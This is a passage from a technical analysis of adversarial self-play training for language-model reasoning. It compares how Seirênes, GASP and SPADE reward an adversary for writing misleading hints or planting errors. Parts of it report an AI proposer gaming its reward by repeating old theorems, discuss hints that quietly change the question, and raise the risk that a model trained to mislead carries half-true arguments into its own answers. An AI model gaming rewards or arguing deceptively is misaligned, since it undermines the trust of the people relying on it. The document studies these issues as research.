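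Keeping the groups separate matters because the prompts differ in difficulty. If GRPO compared all 24 answers from the example together, the 15 correct ones would each get the same advantage, +0.77. With separate groups, a correct answer gets +1.73 under hint A and +0.38 under hint B. The larger update goes to the rare rollouts that succeed despite a damaging hint. Eight rollouts per group is reasonable for hints of medium strength but too few for very strong hints. Bay and Yearick calculate that about 10 rollouts give nearly the full update of a very large group when the model succeeds half the time, but that it takes about 70 at a 5% success rate.

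The adversary earns the most reward from hints that make the reasoner fail every time, but the reasoner learns the most from hints that make it fail half the time. Suppose the reasoner solves a problem in all eight clean rollouts. A hint that reduces this to four earns the adversary +0.5 and produces the strongest update, because the group is evenly split. A hint that reduces it to zero earns +1 but gives the reasoner nothing to learn from, because all eight rollouts get the same mark. This may not matter much in practice, because the average gap between clean and misled accuracy during training is only a few percentage points, though that average could still include some hints that defeat every rollout.

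### What does subtracting the clean success rate change?

It may seem that the subtraction changes which hints the adversary learns to write, by removing the reward for failures that would have happened anyway. With REINFORCE, it mostly doesn't. The gap can also be written as a difference between failure rates:

$$\hat\Delta(q,h)=\big(1-\hat p(q,h)\big)-\big(1-\hat p(q)\big)$$

The second term is the failure rate without a hint, which is the same for every hint on that problem. The adversary can't choose the problem, so it can't influence this term. Subtracting the same amount from the reward of every possible hint leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a policy can't make every hint more probable or every hint less probable, and an equal push on all of them cancels out. On average, then, the gap teaches the adversary to prefer the same hints as a plain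 reward for making the reasoner fail. (The equality isn't exact, because dividing by the length of the hint gives shorter hints a larger push per token when rewards are positive.)

The subtraction reduces noise. If the model never solves a problem, a plain reward for failure would give both hints 1, and the update would make both more probable just because the adversary sampled them. These updates would cancel over many samples, but until then they would move the weights at random. The subtraction gives both hints 0, so the weights don't move. The advantage in PAIRED is different because its adversary designs the task itself, so the subtraction changes which tasks are worth designing.

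GASP rewards its polluter whenever the agent fails, with no subtraction, but uses only problems that the model already solves reliably.

### Why two hints don't make a group

The adversary could also use GRPO, by comparing the hints written for the same problem. With only two hints, though, this would discard the size of the gap between their rewards. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in a group of two, the advantage is always +1 for the higher reward and −1 for the lower, however far apart they are. In the example, the rewards are +0.5 and −0.125. Their mean is 0.1875 and their standard deviation is 0.3125, so hint A gets (0.5 − 0.1875)/0.3125 = +1 and hint B gets −1.

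Suppose two hints receive rewards of +0.5 and +0.375. Both are effective, and they differ by a single rollout, which could easily be luck. GRPO would still give them advantages of +1 and −1, so training would discourage the second hint as strongly as it discouraged hint B. REINFORCE would make both hints more probable, by slightly different amounts.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), "It Takes Two" found that GRPO with two rollouts per problem matches or beats GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. A solver's marks are 0 or 1, so when two rollouts differ, they always differ by the same amount, and keeping only the sign of the difference loses nothing. The gap, however, takes many values, so keeping only the sign discards information about how much damage the hint did.

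Zhang and colleagues say they use two hints and REINFORCE by default because each extra hint requires eight more long rollouts. They suggest a GRPO-style update when there are enough hints per problem to rank them properly. Another option would be to subtract the average of the two rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. That would keep the size of the difference between the hints, but two equally effective hints would both get zero.

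### How noisy is the reward?

Eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Suppose the reasoner's true success rates are 75% without hint A and 25% with it. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25}{8}+\frac{0.25\times 0.75}{8}}\approx 0.22$$

Hint A's measured gap of 0.5 is probably a real effect, but another set of rollouts could easily have given 0.3 or 0.7. Hint B's gap of −0.125 has a standard error of about 0.19, so we can't tell whether the hint helped, hurt or did nothing. On a problem the model solves 75% of the time, a hint with no effect would still earn +0.25 or more about 19% of the time.

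REINFORCE is known for noisy updates, and Zhang and colleagues argue that averaging the marks over eight rollouts on each side makes it workable. Averaging does reduce the noise, since the standard error for hint A would be 0.61 with only one rollout on each side. But measuring a single hint's gap to within 0.05 would take about 150 rollouts on each side, far too many to run for every hint.

Training also averages across problems, which tends to cancel the remaining chance errors because they are independent between problems and as likely to raise a reward as to lower it. For 256 problems like the one in the example, with two hints each, the standard error of the average gap is about 1.2 percentage points. In the main run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the average gap in a batch was above 3 points in 56% of training steps and above 4 points in 35%. The average gap in a typical batch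 is about three times its standard error, which is large enough to detect that the hints are working overall but not to identify which ones are.

Noise of this size probably leads the adversary to learn broad, reusable tricks rather than hints tailored to a particular problem. If appeals to symmetry lower success on many geometry problems, the effect will add up over hundreds of hints. A trick that works on only one problem can be tried far fewer times. The run had 6,853 problems and about 200 batches of 256, so each problem came up around seven times on average, with two new hints each time.

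Averaging can't remove an error that always has the same sign. If adding any text to the prompt lowers the reasoner's success rate by two points, the average gap will include those two points however large the batch is. The two hints on a problem also share one estimate of the clean success rate, so if that estimate is too high by chance, both hints get too much reward. This error averages out across many problems, but it makes two hints on one problem less informative than two hints on different problems.

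### Can a hint change the question?

The verifier's mark is fair only if the reasoner is still answering the original question. Suppose the adversary writes a hint for the powers-of-2 problem with an instruction to count triples that differ only in order as one. A reasoner that follows it would give four triples instead of 16, and the verifier would mark it wrong. The adversary would get the same reward as for a hint that caused a mathematical mistake.

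Zhang and colleagues state that a hint interferes with the reasoner "without altering the underlying problem". This is true in the sense that every prompt contains the full problem and, as they also note in their code repository, the verifier scores hinted answers against the original answer. But the reasoner responds to the whole prompt, so a hint can affect how it reads the problem. The adversary is instructed to write a hint rather than a new question, and the reasoner receives the notice that the hint may not help. Beyond these two safeguards, the method does not check whether a hint has changed the apparent meaning of the problem.

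In two published examples, Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out one answer but gave another after reading a hint written by the trained 4-billion-parameter adversary. The first problem, about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2024, includes an irrelevant remark about a set of ten elements. Gemini found the correct answer, 1014, but then took the remark and the hint as signs of a different interpretation of the question and answered 2014. In the second problem, about flipping coins in a circle, Gemini found that one coin ends up heads down, which conflicted with the hint. Its reasoning was that "every third coin", a phrase that appears in the hint but not in the problem, might have a special meaning, and it gave the hint's answer.

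Neither hint openly redefined the question, and the verifier was right to reject both answers. But Gemini had already done the mathematics correctly and then answered the wrong question. Training on hints like these teaches a model to prioritize the wording of the problem over later remarks about it. This is useful, but it is closer to following the right instruction than to reasoning better.

The gap does not filter out hints that change the question. PAIRED's two agents face the same maze, but in Seirênes only one of the two sets of rollouts includes the hint, so a hint that made the reasoner answer a different question every time would earn the highest possible reward. People or another model could read a sample of hints and judge whether each one leaves the question unchanged, which would show how common the problem is during training.

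### SPADE: a reward for hints that help

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use a similar gap with the hint on the other side. In this method, from August, one model plays both an environment designer and a reasoning agent. The designer writes a complete game or tool-use task as a Python program, together with a hint that is meant to help. The agent then plays the environment e with and without the hint h, and the designer's reward is based on the difference between its average scores:

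$$r_D(e)=\bar r(e\mid h)-\bar r(e)$$

SPADE's reward is high when the agent fails a task alone but succeeds with a hint, which suggests that the task is just beyond its present ability. The reward is near zero when the agent succeeds either way or fails either way. In one published example, a hint that narrowed the agent's search raised its average score from 0.30 to 0.65. Seirênes instead rewards text that makes the model fail problems it would otherwise solve.

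The two rewards also have different loopholes. SPADE's designer earns nothing for an impossible environment, because the hint can't help the agent there. Its gap therefore protects against impossible tasks, while the gap in Seirênes does not. But SPADE's designer could earn a large reward with a game that depends on a fact only the hint reveals. The call that writes the hint is given the environment's source code, which the agent never sees. The prompt forbids giving away the exact answer, but a hint can still supply most of the solution. In another example, the hint gave the agent almost the entire sequence of moves it needed, and the agent's average score rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

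A gap of zero also means something different in each method. Liu, Yu and colleagues prove that the gap is zero and the agent plays every environment as well as it can once neither role can do better by changing its own behaviour. The proof relies on the idealised assumptions that a hint always raises the agent to its best possible performance and that the agent can learn to do the same things without the hint. No similar conclusion holds for Seirênes, because a model that ignores every hint and solves half of its problems has a gap of zero on all of them. The adversary's reward can therefore disappear without the model getting any better at mathematics, and any improvement on clean problems has to come through the clean and hinted losses.

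In practice, SPADE's reward combines the gap, with negative values replaced by zero, and a difficulty score, weighted 0.4 and 0.6. The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins between 40% and 60% of the time without the hint. This addresses the mismatch found in Seirênes, because the designer now earns the most when the agent's results are mixed, and mixed results give GRPO the most training signal. However, replacing negative gaps with zero removes the chance errors that lower the reward and keeps those that raise it, so a useless hint earns a small reward on average. Seirênes keeps the negative values, which lets the errors cancel.

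SPADE's results suggest that a method can work even with a noisy gap. SPADE measures each gap with 16 plays on each side, twice as many as Seirênes, but the average gap still fell below zero for long stretches of training with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. It stayed positive only with the 30-billion-parameter model. The smaller models still improved by an average of 5.2 and 5.7 points across eight benchmarks, although the difficulty part of the reward may account for much of that improvement.

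Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested a different reward for the designer, based on how far the agent's score on an environment departed from its recent average on similar ones. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average rose from 50.2 to 55.9 under this reward and to 58.3 under the combination of gap and difficulty. This supports the combination but doesn't show how much the gap contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran no comparable test for Seirênes, leaving other adversary rewards to future work. The most informative alternative would be a plain reward for failure. If subtracting the clean success rate mainly reduces noise, adversaries trained with and without the subtraction should learn to write similar hints, but those trained with it should learn faster.

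## How can one set of weights learn both roles without the training breaking down?

Seirênes trains one set of weights on three losses, and its two roles earn their rewards for opposite outcomes. Training like this can break down in at least four ways:

- The adversary always wins or never does, so every hinted group has identical marks and the reasoner learns nothing from it.
- The roles' gradients conflict, so that an update which improves the hints makes the solutions worse, or the reverse.
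- The data goes stale, because the model has changed since it wrote the text it is learning from.
- The adversary finds a way to earn its reward without writing the kind of hint that the designers wanted.

An adversary that never wins does limited damage, because training falls back to clean RL on the problems the model hasn't mastered, using about three times the compute. It is worse if the adversary always wins, because every hint then earns a positive reward equal to the clean success rate. The updates reinforce whatever the adversary has just written, and nothing pushes it back toward weaker hints that the reasoner could learn from.

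In one experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), a proposer learned to game its reward. It saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. Its reward was higher when training on the new theorem would move the solver's weights in the same direction as training on the old proof. The easiest way to do that was to repeat the old theorem, and by iteration 75, near-copies made up 96% of the eligible proposals. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. In Seirênes, the corresponding loophole is a hint that changes the apparent meaning of the question, and the training loop has no similar correction.

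### Three queues

Seirênes sorts the texts from each round into three streams, one for each loss, and discards any text that gives no training signal. It queues the rest until there are enough for an update.

| Stream | What it trains | What it discards | Size of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Solutions without a hint | Groups with identical marks | 128 groups (1,024 rollouts) |
| Adversary | Hints | Hints with a gap of exactly zero | 256 hints |
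| Hinted | Solutions with a hint | Groups with identical marks | 128 groups (1,024 rollouts) |

Discarding empty groups stops them from diluting an update, though it doesn't create any signal. DAPO's repeated sampling also prevents this dilution but can have usable groups left over, whereas Seirênes keeps the surplus for the next update.

The queues also allow for streams that fill at different speeds. A round of 256 problems produces at most 256 clean groups but up to 512 hinted ones. If 44% of groups had identical marks, as Bay and Yearick estimated for a different dataset, about 143 clean and 287 hinted groups would remain. That is just enough for one clean update and more than enough for two hinted ones. When a queue is full, Seirênes pauses sampling for that stream.

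The training program deletes surplus data once it is more than three optimizer steps old. The three streams change the same weights, so an update from any of them makes the data in all three queues older. GRPO's probability ratio ρ partly corrects for the age of the data, but the adversary loss has no such ratio. A stored hint's gap was also measured against an earlier version of the reasoner, and the current version may have learned to resist that hint. The three-step limit keeps both errors small.

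### Does separating the updates keep the roles from interfering?

Zhang and colleagues say that separate streams ensure that gradients from clean reasoning don't interfere with those from the other two losses. This is too strong. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on the adversary loss and then one on the hinted loss. The new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{hinted}}(\theta)$$

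which is almost the same result as one step on the sum of the two losses. If the gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel either way. (The optimizer in Seirênes, AdamW, also rescales each step, but that doesn't remove a conflict.) GASP alternates between its two roles on shared weights, so the same applies there.

Separate streams allow a sensible comparison within each group and control over how much each role contributes. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that mixing roles can erase the training signal. If one GRPO group scores the same output for both players of a zero-sum game, its advantage is r/σ as one player and −r/σ as the other, so the update is zero. The roles in Seirênes write different texts, so this exact cancellation can't occur, but the gap that scores a hint and the mark that scores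 a solution still shouldn't be compared on one scale.

Hints are much shorter than solutions, so it matters to control how much each role contributes to the gradient. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained shared models in which some roles write solutions and another judges or combines them. On mathematics problems, the judging role wrote much shorter texts than the solving roles. Averaging the loss over each text's own tokens gave the judging role well over its proportional share of the gradient, and the solving roles learned slowly. A separate update for the hints avoids this problem, but the balance between the roles then depends on how many updates each one gets.

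Opposed rewards don't necessarily produce opposed gradients. The adversary is rewarded for writing a misleading hint under one prompt, not for solving badly under another, so a model could in principle become good at both. Whether the gradients conflict has to be measured. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts, found that the attacker's and defender's gradients conflict when both roles use the same weights. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients for reasoning and for calling tools are nearly at right angles, and treats this as interference. But a small step at right angles to another role's gradient barely changes that role's loss, so this is weaker evidence of harm. Neither result gives the angle between the gradients for writing misleading hints and for solving mathematics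 problems.

### What does each problem cost?

For every problem, Seirênes generates 24 solutions and two hints, while clean RL with the same group size generates eight solutions. If every output reaches its maximum length, Seirênes uses about 397,000 tokens and clean RL uses 131,000. The hints account for only 1% of the Seirênes total, and nearly all of the extra tokens come from the solutions generated to test whether the hints work.

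Overlapping the stages recovers some of the time. The adversary doesn't need to see the clean solutions, so the program submits the prompts for stages 1 and 2 together. Solutions vary in length, which leaves processors idle while the longest ones finish, and the short hints fit into those gaps. Stage 3 starts as soon as the hints are ready, and the verifier checks the clean answers while the model writes the hinted ones. A round then takes roughly as long as two stages rather than three. In a test with one hint per problem, the clean solutions took about 401 seconds per round and the hinted ones about 406. With two hints, the hinted solutions would take at most twice as long.

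The REINFORCE update for the adversary also saves time because it needs only two hints. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a proposer to write questions and a solver to search for the answers. Using GRPO for both roles raised average accuracy to 50.9%, from 49.5% with REINFORCE for the proposer, but it also raised generation time from 83 to 504 seconds per step.

Even with these savings, a round of Seirênes takes longer than a round of clean RL, so Zhang and colleagues also compare the two methods over equal training time.

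### Retiring mastered problems

The model learns nothing from a problem it always solves, with or without a hint, yet such a problem takes 26 generations. Seirênes therefore removes a problem from the active pool after one round in which every solution is correct. Of the 6,853 problems used for the 4-billion-parameter model, it had removed 20% by step 50, 40% by step 100 and 52% by step 206.

From these numbers, Zhang and colleagues estimate that retirement saved 33.9% of the compute. The estimate is essentially the average share of problems in retirement over the run, assuming every problem takes the same amount of compute. They call it an upper bound because the longest solutions determine how long a batch takes, and mastered problems rarely produce those. If the batch size stays at 256, the saved compute goes into more work on problems the model still gets wrong, rather than into shorter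 rounds.

One perfect round is a fairly strict test. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time, with or without a hint, has an 8% chance of passing all 24 attempts. If only the eight clean attempts counted, the chance would be 43%. But each problem comes up about seven times, so a fair number at this level would still pass a round by luck and be retired.

To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave the model eight new attempts at every retired problem, without hints. They did the same for a version of DAPO that retires a problem after eight correct clean solutions.

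| | Seirênes | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on retired problems | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| Solved in all eight attempts | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Solved in fewer than four | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Seirênes evidently retires few problems that the model can't solve when they appear without hints. The audit included no hints, so it doesn't show that the model resists them on the retired problems.

This matters because the published rule can retire problems that the model still fails when given a hint. The rule requires perfect marks only from hinted groups that pass the filter, which removes groups with identical marks. Any group that passes has mixed marks, so it always blocks retirement. The removed groups are not checked, even if all eight solutions were wrong. As written, the rule would retire a problem that the model always solves alone and never solves with either hint, which is where the adversary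 is most effective. The code may not follow the formula literally, and such cases are probably rare, given an average gap of a few percentage points.

Retirement removes problems on which hints have no effect, so the average gap over the remaining problems can rise even if the adversary hasn't improved.

### A run of 699 updates

Self-play can look healthy for a few hundred steps and then fail. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 699 main updates (roughly 2,100 counting each stream separately), about three times as long as their main runs. Accuracy on AIME 2025 and AIME 2026 rose over the run, and the model's success rate stayed lower with hints than without them. The adversary was still writing hints that worked, although part of that gap could come from adding any text at all.

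The adversary's entropy, which measures how spread out its choices are at each token, stayed higher than the reasoner's. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to there being many more ways to be plausibly wrong than to be right. They also interpret it as continued exploration of different misleading strategies, but entropy alone can't show that, because an adversary could phrase one trick in many ways and still have high entropy. Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of the R-Zero proposer's loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds of training, and that standard measures of repeated wording missed it. Sorting the hints by the kind of mistake they encourage would be a better test of whether the adversary's strategies stay varied.

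The numerical diagnostics were also stable. The estimated KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved between writing a text and training on it, never exceeded 0.003 in any stream, and gradient norms stayed below 0.85. Clipping affected less than 0.1% of tokens on average in the two reasoner streams. These figures rule out sudden jumps and suggest that the data in the queues was fresh enough. However, 2,100 small steps can still add up to a large change, and Seirênes has no penalty for drifting from the original model.

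One run shows that the loop can last this long, but not how often it does. The main runs on three models give some further evidence of stability, but they were shorter. The long run also used the model with the lowest starting scores, which had the most left to learn. The 4-billion-parameter model had retired half of its problems by step 206, so a run of the same length might leave it with little to train on.

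### Does the reward or the data decide whether training collapses?

Seirênes relies heavily on the adversary's reward to keep training stable. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that self-play depends more on which self-made tasks enter training than on how training rewards them. In their main experiment, one model (Qwen3-4B-Base) writes short Python programs as the proposer and predicts their output as the solver, with a different prompt for each role. The proposer's reward is higher when the solver is right less often.

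The experiments varied the source of the rewards and a filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward came either from running the program or from agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched. The proposer's reward used either the program's real output or the output the proposer claimed. The experiments were then repeated with a tiny programming language in which every valid program outputs exactly one integer. The table gives the final accuracy, with ranges where the proposer's reward varied.

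| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Real output | Off | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Agreement | Off | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

With the filter, every combination of rewards worked, even those in which the solver never learned the correct answer. Without it, every combination failed on Python, for two reasons. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Under the reward for real outputs, training filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or formatting details, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

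Giving the proposer access to the truth could even speed up the failure. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no filter, training collapsed faster with a proposer scored against real outputs than with one scored against its own claims. Pu and colleagues explain that a proposer scored against real outputs writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily.

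The filter also had to be strict. In runs where both roles used the weaker rewards, admitting 5% of the failed programs lowered accuracy on test problems only from 0.674 to 0.668, but it increased the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training from 0.16 to 0.44. Admitting 40% lowered test accuracy to 0.004.

Seirênes is less prone to either kind of failure because its problems and their answers are fixed in advance. The closest match in the table is the set of runs using the tiny language with real outputs and no filter, which didn't collapse but didn't clearly improve either. Fixing the problems therefore serves much the same purpose in Seirênes as the filter does for invented programs.

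However, the model writes its own hints, and nothing filters out those that change the apparent question. Such a hint is like a program with no stable output, in that sound reasoning can earn zero reward. The harm should be smaller than with such a program, because the original problem stays in the prompt and the model also trains on it without hints in the clean stream. *Survive or Collapse* supports keeping the problems fixed, but it doesn't test this situation, so it can't show that the choice of adversary reward is unimportant.

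Both methods have a limited supply of useful material. Even with the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs were entering training in the later stages, and learning stalled. Seirênes starts with a fixed stock of problems and gradually retires them.

### Should the two roles share weights?

The simplest reason to share weights is to save memory. *UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training several roles together, notes that separate models encourage specialisation but need more memory and computation. Sharing also helps the adversary keep up with the reasoner. Writing a convincing wrong argument about an Olympiad problem takes some mathematical skill, and an adversary that shares the reasoner's weights benefits from everything the reasoner learns. A separate adversary would have to learn that skill from its own noisy reward.

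Skill might also transfer from writing to solving, if practice at writing misleading context helps a model notice it. Related methods offer little evidence for this. Dineen and colleagues tested R-Zero's proposer, which has its own weights, on ordinary problems. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 38.9% before training and 38.8% after. In its coding experiments, *CompassPlay* compares a shared model trained in both roles with one trained only to solve. With a standard difficulty reward, the shared model scored 56.9% on coding and 47.7% on mathematics, against 55.0% and 48.0% for the solver-only model. The solver-only figures come from one run, and better practice problems could explain the gain on coding. Proposing problems is also a different skill from writing misleading hints.

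The argument against sharing weights is most developed in safety training, where an attacker tries to get harmful responses out of a defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, warn that shared weights can entangle the two objectives and that the attacker may refuse to write attacks. They also argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They accept that sharing may make sense when one role sets mathematics problems for the other.

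Seirênes falls between these cases. Its roles compete, but a model that can write misleading hints on request can still be good at mathematics. The risk is that the model also starts using half-true arguments in its own solutions or in hints meant to help. The verifier would detect this only when it changed a final answer. Asking the trained model for honest hints and having people check them would test for this more directly than any benchmark score.

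Adversarial training with shared weights can work for safety training. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. The resulting model resisted harmful requests better than models trained only to defend. Self-play also produced more varied attacks than training only the attacker, which produced a few clusters of similar ones. Paulus and colleagues report a better balance of safety and usefulness with two separate models, but they also changed the rewards and the training algorithm, so their result doesn't show that separate weights caused the improvement.

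Zeng and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of shared and separate weights for roles that cooperate. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics and code, using three kinds of workflow. Either all the roles shared one adapter (a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model), or each type of role had its own. Separate adapters learned faster in nearly every comparison and reached a higher peak in most. For example, when three solvers answered a mathematics problem and a fourth role combined their answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model peaked at 50.9% with separate adapters and 46.5% with a shared one.

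Much of that difference came from how the shared training weighted the roles. When Zeng and colleagues adjusted the loss for the length of each role's texts, the shared adapter in this workflow learned almost as fast as the separate adapters and peaked at about the same level. It then declined, as the separate adapters had, whereas the original shared version had stayed at its peak. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

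In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one role to search for evidence and another to answer questions with it. A shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but separate adapters overtook it and kept extending their lead. If competing roles behave the same way, sharing could look better in a run of 200 rounds but worse in a longer one.

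No published experiment appears to make this comparison for misleading context, and Zhang and colleagues leave versions with two models to future work. Giving each role its own adapter would make the test practical, because both roles could use the same frozen model and the extra memory would be small. It would also weaken the case for sharing weights to save memory. Experiments still need to test whether an adversary with its own adapter could keep up with the reasoner once it no longer received the reasoner's improvements.

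## What changes when the misleading text sits inside the model's own reasoning?

In Seirênes, the misleading hint is part of the prompt, along with a notice that the hint may not help. GASP inserts the misleading text, unmarked, into the model's own unfinished solution. The model then has to continue from a step that looks like one it has just written.

Language models are worse at catching errors in their own reasoning than in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often a model corrects an error in its own output with how often it corrects the same error when someone else supplies it. The shortfall, called the self-correction blind spot, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% for 14 open models, which fell by 89.3% when "Wait" was appended. These models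 could evidently find many of the errors but didn't check for them without a prompt.

### Planting an error

GASP prepares and uses each training case in five steps:

1. Before training, the initial model attempts each of 7,500 problems from MATH four times. Only problems with four correct answers stay in the training set.
2. During training, the current model writes a correct solution to one of these problems.
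3. The program cuts the solution off after 0, 25, 50 or 75% of its reasoning.
4. The adversary rewrites the next passage, about a tenth of the reasoning, so that it contains a plausible error.
5. The reasoner continues from the rewritten passage, and the verifier checks its final answer.

Suppose the problem asks for the 21st term of the sequence 1, 10, 19, and so on. A correct solution finds the common difference, 10 − 1 = 9, and then the term, 1 + 20 × 9 = 181. The adversary could change the subtraction to 10 − 1 = 8, an edit its prompt gives as an example. A reasoner that continues from this error gets 161 unless it checks the subtraction and corrects it.

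GASP prompts its adversary to lightly edit a passage, keeping its style, so that at least one mathematical statement becomes false, preferably by changing an existing number. The adversary must not state a final answer or mention that anything is wrong. Seirênes instead requires hints that avoid blatant falsehoods. GASP therefore mostly trains the reasoner to catch local slips, such as a wrong difference or index, whereas Seirênes trains it to question a suggested approach. GASP's adversary also sees the correct passage it is replacing, so it can identify which edits make the passage wrong.

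### Why the simpler reward needs screened problems

GASP's adversary receives a reward of 1 if the reasoner's final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. GRPO then compares several rewrites of the same passage.

GASP's reward doesn't separate failures caused by the text from failures that would have happened anyway. Suppose the adversary writes a passage that has no effect. The passage still earns a reward of 1 in 80% of tests on a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, but in only 5% of tests on a problem that the model solves 95% of the time. In Seirênes, the average reward would be about zero in both cases, because it measures the gap from the clean success rate. GASP runs no clean rollouts for comparison, so it removes the hard problems instead.

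Like the subtraction in Seirênes, the screening mainly reduces noise, because comparing rewrites of the same passage already cancels their shared failure rate. The test is fairly loose because, with four attempts, a problem the model solves 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing, and one it solves half the time has a 6% chance. Since GASP has no clean loss, any improvement on ordinary problems has to carry over from practice at repairing corrupted solutions.

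### When success is rare

A planted error can turn a problem that the model reliably solves into one that it almost always fails. If each continuation recovers with probability p, a group of G continuations contains at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

When each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that a group contains at least one success is about 15% for a group of 8 and 73% for a group of 64, the size that GASP uses. Groups with only failures produce no update.

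A group with a single success does produce an update, but a noisy one. In a group of 64, the successful rollout gets an advantage of +7.94 and each failure gets −0.13. Li and colleagues derive the ratio of signal to noise in the update when k of the G rollouts succeed:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(k)=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}{V_1/k+V_0/(G-k)}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average gradients of correct and wrong rollouts, and V₁ and V₀ measure how much individual gradients vary around them. If V₁ and V₀ are equal, four successes out of 64 give nearly twice the ratio of one success, and 16 successes give about three and a half times. Under the same condition, the ratio peaks when half the group succeeds and then falls because failures become scarce. This contradicts Li and colleagues' conclusion that the ratio always rises with the number of successes.

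The adversary has the same problem because its reward is the reverse of the reasoner's. If every continuation fails, every rewrite earns a reward of 1, and these equal rewards give GRPO no training signal.

It isn't clear how severe the shortage was in practice, because Li and colleagues call recovery very rare at first but don't give its rate during training. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the four untrained models recovered from errors planted by GPT-5 between 12.4% and 14.7% of the time. At 12.4%, a group of 64 would average about eight successes and almost always contain at least one. The MATH problems used in training are harder, and there may be many passages from which a model never recovers even if its average is well above zero. Still, the shortage may have been milder than the 2% example suggests.

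### Repair guidance

GASP makes recoveries more common by also training the model on corrections. To generate one, it gives the model the problem, the correct opening, and both the original and corrupted versions of the next passage, then prompts it for roughly one to four sentences that could follow the corrupted version and correct it. In the sequence example, the correction might be "Wait, 10 − 1 is 9, so the common difference is 9."

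Training then makes this correction more probable when the model sees only the corrupted version. If w is the correction and s is the problem with the correct opening and the corrupted passage, the reasoner's objective is

$$J_{\text{guided}}(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\log\pi_\theta(w\mid s)$$

The weight λ is 0.07 for the three smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. It falls to zero over the final steps, so by the end the reasoner learns only from the verifier's scores.

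The second term is imitation learning, in which the model copies a version of itself that was given the correct passage. That passage shows where the error is, which a mark of 0 or 1 doesn't. The program already has this information because it knows which passage the adversary replaced. Li and colleagues describe GASP as using only outcome verification. That is right in that GASP needs no human labels or stronger model, but the guidance contains much more information than the verifier's mark. They also don't describe any check that a correction is right before the model trains on it.

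Training alternates between five optimizer steps for the reasoner and five for the adversary. Li and colleagues say each role stays fixed while the other trains, but this can't be literally true because the two roles share weights.

### Are the model's own corrections better than a teacher's?

A stronger model could write the corrections instead. Li and colleagues argue that a model learns more from its own, because it already gives them a higher probability than it gives GPT-5's corrections of similar length. Their proof estimates how much one small training step on a correction w raises the chance of a correct final answer:

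1. The step moves the weights in the direction that makes w more probable.
2. This helps to the extent that the same direction also makes successful continuations more probable.
3. The successful continuations that begin with w contribute an amount proportional to π<sub>θ</sub>(w | s), the probability that the model would have written w anyway.
4. The proof treats everything else as negligible. It assumes near-orthogonality, meaning that in a space with as many dimensions as the model has weights, the gradients of different texts are almost at right angles.

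The estimated improvement is

$$\Delta J\approx\eta\,\omega\;\pi_\theta(w\mid s)\;Q\;\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(w\mid s)\big\rVert^2$$

where η is the step size, ω is the weight on the guidance, and Q is the chance of success once the model has written w. If two corrections differ only in probability, and one is ten times as probable as the other, it gives ten times the improvement.

The proof depends on gradients being nearly orthogonal, which is hard to accept here. π<sub>θ</sub>(w | s) is the probability of one exact wording. For a 50-token correction averaging 70% probability per token, that is about 2 in 100 million. The neglected terms include every successful continuation with a different wording, and together they would have to be much smaller still. But "10 − 1 is 9, not 8" and "the difference should be 9" require nearly the same change in behaviour, so their gradients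 are unlikely to be orthogonal. If they were, training on one would have no effect on the other, and guidance would help only when the model repeated a correction word for word.

The comparison also assumes gradients of similar size. A text the model is already certain to write has a gradient of zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The most probable correction therefore can't always be the most useful one.

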